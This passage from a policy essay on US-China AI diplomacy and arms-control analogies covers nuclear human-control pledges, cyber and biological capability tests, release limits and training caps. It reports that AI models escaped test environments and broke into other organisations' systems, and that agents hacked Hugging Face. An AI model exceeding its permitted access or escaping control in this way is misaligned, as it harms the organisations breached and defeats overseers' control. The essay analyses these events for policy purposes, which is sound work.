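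The leaders also agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the first such talks under Trump. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators distrusted the American motive. They thought Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

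Xi came to Washington in September and urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The American record of the results is a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes its two main commitments on AI:

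- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", with the next meeting by November
- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and proposals to ban superintelligence are about this kind of AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue's title is not evidence that the two governments planned to discuss a ban.

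In a one-page account, China confirmed the channel and a dialogue in November. It also said the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct link that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel or what each side would have to tell the other. A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

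Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The report is a short item on a financial news site, so it is weak evidence for the exact phrase. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but he did not define it.

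There is a fuller account of the promise on military decisions, though it comes from one side. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on American television the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the wording. Bessent put it in three ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
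- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version would cover a drone choosing which truck to hit. The other two probably would not, unless the attack counted as major. All three cover nuclear use, so Trump's government appears to have kept at least the substance of Biden's promise. As of late November, neither side had explained how the new promise would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

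### The White House accord with AI companies

On 29 September 2026, three days after Xi returned to Beijing, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company training or deploying frontier models should have:

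1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
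4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on the findings.

The accord is not legally binding. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. It also names no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). A company that advertised its audits and then skipped them might face claims under existing law that it had misled customers or investors.

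The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. They also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. But none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or withhold it. Mahmood objects that the accord leaves out autonomous weapons, and suspects it could give companies an excuse to cut spending they can no longer afford.

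### The incidents of 2026

Before the accord, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models had gone beyond their tests. The heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September. Mahmood attributes this to the escape of AI agents that hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face, attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research and growing public anxiety.

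The incidents clearly influenced the accord, whose clause on hacking closely matches what the companies had disclosed. Their effect on diplomacy is less certain, because Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start AI talks, before Meta's disclosure in August and Anthropic's latest in September. Like Starfish Prime in 1962, the accidents may have added urgency to an effort that governments had begun for other reasons. They best explain the part of the September agreement that sets up a channel for incidents.

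### How the nuclear promise resembles the resolution of 1963

The Lima statement and Resolution 1884 are both non-binding declarations with no provision for inspection. In both, the United States promised not to do something it had already decided against. Each was also narrow and did not limit the wider competition. American and Soviet engineers kept building missiles after 1963, and American and Chinese engineers can put AI into almost any other part of their armed forces.

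The Lima promise is weaker than Resolution 1884. The superpowers negotiated the resolution's text together, and the General Assembly then addressed it to every state. The Lima promise is one sentence in two separate summaries of a meeting, and it includes only two of the nine nuclear-armed states. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, is not a party to it.

### What a state gives up

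The promise rules out a system that could order a nuclear strike without a human decision. The main military use of such a system would be to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces.

The Soviet Union came close to building one with Perimeter, a system that went on duty in 1985. By most accounts, leaders could switch it on in a crisis, and its sensors would then check for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the high command. If the sensors detected both, officers in a protected bunker could order the remaining missiles to launch. Although Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack enough to build Perimeter, they left the decision to launch to people.

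Other methods provide most of the same protection. Submarines can survive a first strike, and a government can authorise surviving commanders to act. Leaders also have a political reason to keep the decision for themselves. The forbidden option is therefore worth little to a country with a large, well-protected force, much as bombs in orbit were worth little to countries with ICBMs. It would be worth more to a country whose few missiles might not survive a first strike.

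Autonomy in conventional weapons is much more valuable. A drone that can find its own target keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. Mahmood describes AI-powered Ukrainian drones damaging three Russian data centres belonging to the technology company Yandex. The narrower Shenzhen promise about major operations is more believable than one covering "any military decisions", which would require both armies to give up something they have good reason to want.

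An automated launch system that misclassified a harmless event as an attack could start a nuclear war that destroyed both countries. If one state automates, its rival gains little by doing the same, because a second automatic system would not protect it from the first and would add another possible source of accidental war. In this respect the promise is easier to keep than the orbital ban, since each side might have responded to the other's orbital weapons by building its own.

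AI does not make missiles fly faster, though speed is the usual argument against the promise. The promise permits uses of AI that could help an attacker find mobile launchers or submarines, which would make a defender more anxious to fire early.

### No launch to observe

A nuclear command system offers outsiders much less to observe than a Soviet satellite did in 1963, when radar could at least detect the launch. In simplified form, the system works like this:

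1. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack.
2. Computers combine the signals and estimate what is coming and where it will land.
3. Officers judge whether the warning is real and brief the country's leader.
4. The leader chooses among prepared options, or decides to do nothing.
5. Staff confirm that the order is genuine and send it.
6. Crews launch the weapons.

Engineers could add AI at any of these steps by installing software on computers already in a guarded building. This requires no launch and may require no new construction. Satellite images would show the same building and antennas. Even a government that had complied for years could change the program in an afternoon and restore the old one before anyone came to inspect it.

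Wiesner's method of counting satellites has no equivalent here. A single program connected to the launch system might control an entire arsenal, so one breach would be militarily significant.

Inspection would be extremely intrusive. Inspectors would need to examine the code, trace its connections to the weapons and confirm that the same code was still running after they left. If the software included an AI model, they could not easily tell from its billions of numbers how it would behave in an unfamiliar crisis. They would also learn how a rival might blind, deceive or break into the command system. This could be one of Coe and Vaynman's cases in which no level of inspection works.

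Outsiders cannot count on a government to reveal an automatic system built to deter an attack, even though such a system can deter only enemies who know about it. The Soviet Union did not announce Perimeter, which became public only in 1993, about eight years after it went on duty.

### How a person can approve a machine's decision

The Lima promise concerns step 4, where a leader decides. A government could automate much of steps 1 to 3 without breaking that promise, even though those steps determine what the leader believes is happening.

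Detection, assessment and the briefing use up part of an ICBM's half-hour flight, and a missile from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner, so a leader might have only a few minutes to decide. Suppose software reports an attack with 98 per cent confidence and recommends one option. The leader can reject that recommendation, but may have no other evidence and would have to do so when a mistake would do the most harm.

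In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launch. Petrov was a useful check because he had grounds for doubt that did not come from the satellite system.

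People do not always have such grounds, or the time to use them. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and its operators, who were formally in control, had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

A very reliable machine can make this problem worse. Suppose a warning system never misses a real attack and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years, while a real attack comes on one day in a million. Over a million days, it would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any given alarm would be false about 99 times in 100. Yet an officer could serve an entire career without seeing the system make a mistake, and that experience would give the officer every reason to trust it.

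These numbers are invented, but they show that the value of human control depends on independent evidence. If officers had a separate source of information that let them catch nine out of ten false alarms, a mistaken recommendation would reach the leader a tenth as often. Their approval would add very little protection if the same software prepared everything on their screens.

The American policy of 2022 partly addresses this problem by requiring a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing" the president. But a person can be involved at every step and merely pass on what the computer reports.

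### Signals and hedges

Like the speeches of 1962, the statements of 2024 and 2026 were easy to make whether or not the governments meant them. American actions have also made them harder to believe. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent insisted that the promise on military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". That is reasonable, since Washington and Moscow also agreed on orbital weapons in the middle of an arms race. But a Chinese official who already suspected that the talks were a tactic would have seen the chip restrictions as further evidence.

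Like the speeches of 1962, the nuclear promise has the advantage that each government can judge from its own experience that the other has little reason to break it. Chinese leaders can believe that an American president wants to keep the final say over nuclear war even if they do not trust Washington.

Signals would be more convincing if they required a government to give something up. A government could keep a warning channel that uses no AI and publicly describe how officers must compare it with the AI-based one. It could practise rejecting a machine's recommendations in exercises, or take some missiles off high alert to give its leaders more time. Other countries could partly observe this last step, and it would reduce the pressure on the person deciding, but it would also make those missiles slower to use.

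Hedging is harder than it was in 1963. The United States could then prepare interceptors against Soviet bombs in orbit, but it has no weapon that disables only the automated part of a rival's command system. A cyberattack on that system could set off the launch it was meant to prevent. The safest hedge is a force that can survive a first strike, because its owner can wait when a warning is uncertain. The new channel for incidents could also help one side explain a malfunction quickly, provided the other side answered and believed the explanation.

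### Are such promises worth having?

The case that these promises are empty is fairly strong. The United States gave up nothing it had planned to do, and there is no public evidence that China did either. "Human control" has no agreed definition, so each government can automate the warning, the analysis and the recommendation and still claim to comply. Neither could expect to catch the other breaking its promise. CNAS's finding that successful bans mostly cover ineffective weapons also applies here, since the two governments promised to avoid the option they valued least and left the more useful ones unrestricted.

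The case for a public promise to keep a person in the launch process holds even if violations go undetected. Officials can cite the promise when a commander or contractor proposes removing that person to save a few minutes, and leaders would find it awkward to defend automated launch openly. If keeping the promise is in each side's own interest, the lack of inspection matters less than it would for a weapon both sides wanted.

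The promise may also lead to more detailed work. After the Washington summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis-management mechanisms could keep relations between the two countries stable for longer than personal diplomacy alone. Officials who meet regularly could agree on what counts as human control, much as American and Soviet officials moved up what Rusk called a ladder of obligations. But the argument holds only if that work takes place, and the Lima sentence was already two years old when Bessent gave three versions of its successor.

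On balance, the promise is a useful statement of policy but poor evidence of what a rival's command system is running. It is most convincing for the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which both leaders already want to control, and least convincing for the software that advises them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they put the Shenzhen promise in writing there, the most valuable addition would be the 2022 American wording on the information that reaches a leader, with a requirement that some of that information come from a source that does not depend on AI.

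## Keeping models with dangerous capabilities out of use

Article IV lets a government build a bombardment satellite and keep it on the ground. A similar rule for AI would let developers train any model, but require them to withhold it or restrict who could use it if tests showed that it could do great harm. Several AI companies already follow a voluntary version of this rule for models that can break into computer systems or help people make biological weapons.

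### Evidence on hacking

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body of the British government, published results from its hardest hacking test so far. The test, called Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. AISI had left a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The models had to break in without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results for three OpenAI models:

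| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is enough to show that its success was not luck. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be less than 5 per cent.

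However, the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-guarded bank.

The speed of improvement is more worrying. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Within eight months, two models had completed a much harder one. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, found a similar jump on a different set of problems. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

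OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating in November, and AISI said its results supported the rating.

### Evidence on biological weapons

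The evidence on biology is more mixed, because a would-be attacker has to do physical work that a model can only describe. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that by early 2025 one OpenAI model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. It was unclear whether such a model could make a beginner competent at laboratory work.

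Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the largest public trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

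Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent compared with 55.3 per cent), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further through the tasks before giving up or running out of time. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

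So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about a modest effect or about the models of December 2026.

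AI helps beginners much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed those with only the internet, and sometimes experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), puts the novices' accuracy at 4.16 times that of the internet-only group. According to a later analysis covered in the review, the trial understates the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume.

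AI companies have to decide what to release before this dispute is settled. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses two thresholds:

- **CB-1:** the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.
- **CB-2:** the model could replace the rare experts whom an attacker would need to develop a new one.

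Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November it again placed its newest model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The CB-1 judgement does not contradict the trial, because it concerns models more than a year newer than those in the trial and Anthropic means it to be cautious.

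### How companies hold capabilities back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 organisations instead of selling it to everyone, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). Since June it has released each new model of this class in two forms, Fable and Mythos, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but safeguards pass some questions about dangerous subjects to a weaker model. Mythos has fewer safeguards and at first went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. By November, organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

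OpenAI did something similar in September when it announced a broad release of Astra but initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

These arrangements are weaker than a ban on deployment. Article IV forbids a nuclear-armed satellite in orbit however well its warhead is secured, while the AI companies sell the dangerous model and rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to risky ones, so a real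 attacker might lose access before the eighth attempt.

The safeguards also block harmless work. In August, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85 per cent fewer biology requests, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a test of general computer tasks, purely because its hacking safeguards interfered. A company may lose customers over such a gap if its competitors have looser safeguards. A common rule would remove that disadvantage, so cautious companies have a reason to want one.

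### The weaknesses in cryptography

In July 2026 Anthropic published details of two new attacks on cryptographic methods, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), welcomed AI's new skill at finding such attacks because the world was already replacing old encryption and still choosing among new methods.

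By December Anthropic had become more secretive. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

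The companies clearly gave up publicity for a major discovery, although they also had commercial and legal reasons to be careful. They did not announce any pause in the research. The secrecy also did harm, because a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, defended this combination of continued research and careful disclosure. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it. A mathematical discovery may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a country that slows its research may learn of a weakness only after its enemies do. Goldwasser co-founded a company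 that sells encryption products, but the argument does not depend on that interest, and Green made a similar one in July.

The argument is strong for cryptography because a replacement already exists, and a few months of secrecy are useful if defenders spend them installing it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The argument is weaker for biology, because discovering a new way to cause disease does not provide a vaccine, and producing one can take much longer than replacing software.

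The episode also exposes a problem with banning only deployment. A bomb in a hangar does nothing, but testing a sufficiently capable model is already a kind of use. Anthropic and OpenAI found these weaknesses while testing models they had not released. In the incidents that several companies disclosed earlier in 2026, models also did damage from inside test environments.

### A launch and a file

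Radar could have detected the launch of a Soviet bomb, but a developer can run a model unseen in the data centre where it was trained, or copy it to another one. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp. Governments might be able to monitor the powerful chips needed to run it, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is running a dangerous model or a harmless one.

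One stolen or secretly used copy of a model may be enough to do great harm, because whoever has it can run it as many times as the available chips allow. One hidden bombardment satellite would have mattered little by comparison. At the median cost in AISI's test, using one copy of a model to attack 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000. Real networks with people defending them would probably cost more to attack.

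A state's private use of a hacking model is much harder to police than a bomb in orbit. Victims may notice the traces of large-scale hacking, but only after the damage has begun, and the traces might not show which model the attacker used.

Inspectors would also have trouble knowing what to measure. Under the INF Treaty, they could tell banned missiles from permitted ones by the neutrons the warheads gave off. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no comparable physical measurement, and that methods for reading a model's internal workings are not yet reliable enough to convince all experts. Inspectors could instead run the model to see what it can do, as AISI did, but a government that wanted to cheat could give them a weaker version.

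These difficulties largely disappear if a rule covers only public release. A developer cannot publish a model in secret, and any government can download a published model and test it. Testing reveals only what the developer has already made public. In this respect, a ban on releasing certain models would be easier to verify than the ban on orbital bombs, because radar could not show what a satellite carried.

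The main weakness of the comparison is that nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas the United States could have demanded the removal of a Soviet bomb found in orbit or tried to shoot it down. A useful rule would therefore require testing before release, and a government would have to trust its rival to test honestly. A false result would come to light once the model was public, so a developer's government would have some reason to insist on honest tests.

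### Why governments will want hacking models

Unlike bombs in orbit, hacking tools are useful in peacetime. Governments use them every day to spy on one another, so a model that does this faster and more cheaply is very valuable. A state that gave up such a model while its rivals kept theirs would lose intelligence and might not know how much it had lost.

Defenders and attackers want the same models because both need to find flaws in software, whether to repair or exploit them. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In their letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), they urged organisations to use "the defenders' window" to fix weaknesses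 that had built up for years. Keeping the best models out of use altogether would take that opportunity away from everyone who complied.

For hacking, limiting who receives a model first therefore makes more sense than banning its use. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers have anything as good, and repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. A quarter of the flaws would be left when the attackers caught up. If the head start were three months, half would be left. These figures are invented, and the real pace of repairs varies widely. A large technology company can update its software in days, while a hospital may keep old equipment for years because replacing it is expensive or would interrupt care.

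The United States and China could not easily share such a head start. Each would want its own defenders to have the model first and would suspect the other's spies of using it at the same time. American companies have already worked with the American government to choose their first users. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as an advantage for American intelligence, even if it also benefits hospitals.

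A narrower promise, such as not using AI to attack the other side's nuclear command system, would require each country to give up less. It would also protect both, because an intrusion into that system could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. But neither government could be sure that the other was keeping the promise.

### Why biological weapons are a better case

Governments have much less reason to want the spread of AI that can help people make biological weapons. An infectious disease can come back to the country that released it, and a terrorist group with a biological weapon would threaten both the United States and China. Nearly every state has joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

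That violation is a reason to doubt promises about state programmes. A limit on public release is meant instead to keep the knowledge from individuals and small groups. A government with a secret programme would still have its own scientists and could train its own models, so it would have little need to oppose the limit. Chan and colleagues expect well-resourced states to gain less from AI relative to their existing abilities, but warn that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms for a state with specialists and advanced laboratories.

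Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices, so a sceptic could object that governments would be restricting useful research for no good reason. But if the models add little to an attacker's abilities today, governments give up little military advantage by agreeing now. The United States and the Soviet Union banned orbital bombs before either had built a force it would have been reluctant to dismantle.

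The harm to medicine is a more serious objection, because vaccine research uses some of the same knowledge as weapons research. Vetted access of the kind Anthropic offers can reduce that harm for established laboratories, but small laboratories and those in poorer countries may find it harder to qualify.

In biology, there is also a second place to stop an attacker, because someone who designs a dangerous sequence on a computer still has to obtain the DNA, often from a commercial supplier that can screen orders. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point, but they warn that AI can help people disguise such sequences from screening systems that look for similarity to known threats. Restricting the models and improving the screening would each make the other more effective.

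### Companies and open-weight models

A limit on release would have to bind many more actors than the orbital ban did. Companies decide whether to release most frontier models, and laboratories all over the world produce specialised biology models. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Among the advanced tools examined closely in the survey and classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source.

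Removing dangerous material from the training data does not reliably make a model safe to publish. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained the published model on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest version of one ability the developers had tried to exclude.

Most of the companies that train frontier models are in the United States or China, so two governments could bind most of them by law, however many there are. The Outer Space Treaty similarly made states responsible for their companies' activities in space. Specialised biology tools are harder to cover, but most require expertise to use. A general-purpose model that can explain every step to a beginner poses a different danger, but far fewer developers can build one.

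Open-weight models would be the hardest part to negotiate. The best ones are Chinese, and publishing them has helped Chinese companies win users abroad. A general ban on open weights would hurt China more than the United States, and Beijing could see it as an attempt to protect American sales. A ban limited to models above a threshold of biological capability would leave Chinese companies free to publish everything else, but more models will cross that threshold as their general capabilities improve.

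Without an agreed threshold, developers tend to compare their models with what is already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American company Reflection tested whether its model Beam would help a novice plan a biological weapon more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, would. Reflection concluded that neither offered material help. The trial was small, had one extreme result and involved no laboratory work, so it is weak evidence that the models are harmless. The comparison makes sense for one company, because withholding a model achieves little if people can already get an equally dangerous one. But if every developer reasons this way, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still look acceptable, which a fixed limit would prevent.

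### What a rule on public release could do

A workable rule might forbid developers from publishing the weights of any model that meaningfully helps a person with basic training make a known biological weapon. Companies could still sell access to a version of such a model with safeguards and give vetted researchers a less restricted one. The American and Chinese militaries could use any model.

A rule on release would resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. CNAS distinguishes agreements that keep others from obtaining a technology from those that limit what the parties themselves may have or use. The non-proliferation treaty let Washington and Moscow keep their own bombs. A rule on release would appeal to powerful states for a similar reason, and other countries could object that it preserved those states' advantage, as many did to the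 nuclear treaty.

The line would be less clear than "no nuclear weapons in orbit" because people can disagree about what counts as meaningful help. Companies currently set and revise their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes made that August. Governments would need a common test, and they would need to keep its most sensitive questions secret so that attackers could not use it as a guide. American and Chinese institutes could run the test on their own countries' models before release and on each other's afterwards.

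Such a rule could delay the spread of dangerous help and make it harder for an individual to get, but it would not stop theft. A thief who copied a model's weights could remove its safeguards, so the rule would also have to require companies to protect the weights. Even a delay would be valuable if governments used it to improve DNA screening and prepare vaccines.

The rule would have to be in place before the first release it was meant to prevent. Anthropic placed its own model above the lower biological threshold in September 2026, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones. If that gap holds, an open-weight developer could be ready to release a similarly capable model during 2027.

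## Limits on training the most capable models

A rule on releasing models applies only after a developer has made a dangerous one. Many researchers therefore propose limits on training itself, which is an earlier stage than any Article IV restricted.

### Why training and not use

A finished model is easy to hide, but training one takes large buildings full of chips and enough electricity for a town. Outsiders therefore have a chance to notice the work before the model exists. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls a large training run "a reasonably visible industrial event".

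Acting early may also be less intrusive. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

Ideally, a limit would apply to what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Most proposals instead base the limit on the number of operations, which are the additions and multiplications that the chips perform during training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

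The number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to danger. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed agreements whose absolute limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

### A duty to declare large runs

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes an agreement between the United States and China that would not cap anything:

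- Each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed number of operations. Undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size would be illegal.
- AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters of chips would keep records that reveal tampering.
- A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips, and would ask for limited access to a site if the evidence suggested a breach.
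- The two governments would agree beforehand on which breaches were significant and what the consequences would be.

The limit is meant to give each country more warning of the other's advances, while letting both keep building more powerful models. Daley does not specify the threshold or propose an exit clause.

### A ban on superintelligence

Other proposals would stop development at a fixed point. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) suggested a worldwide ban on training any model with more than an agreed number of operations. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California have since drafted a full treaty text to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The draft measures chips against the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced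 in 2022.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

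MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says these thresholds should not affect most household and personal computing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be of little use for a banned training run.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the limit, including China's DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about 3×10²⁴ operations. The draft would not recall these models, since many of their weights are public, but it would forbid large changes to them.

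It would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because better methods can replace extra computation. To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could keep track of many of them. A handful of people working with ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

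The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each had a veto. The council must unanimously approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft has no end date. A state could leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, wording that dates from the 1963 test ban. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or disable all its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Other countries could still act against it after it left, with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

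The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice of withdrawal but attaches no such conditions. The harsher terms make sense if one superintelligent system could destroy everyone. But a government that meant to race would have little reason to announce it, and one that feared being unable to leave might never join. Strikes on the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would also risk the kind of catastrophe the agreement is supposed to prevent.

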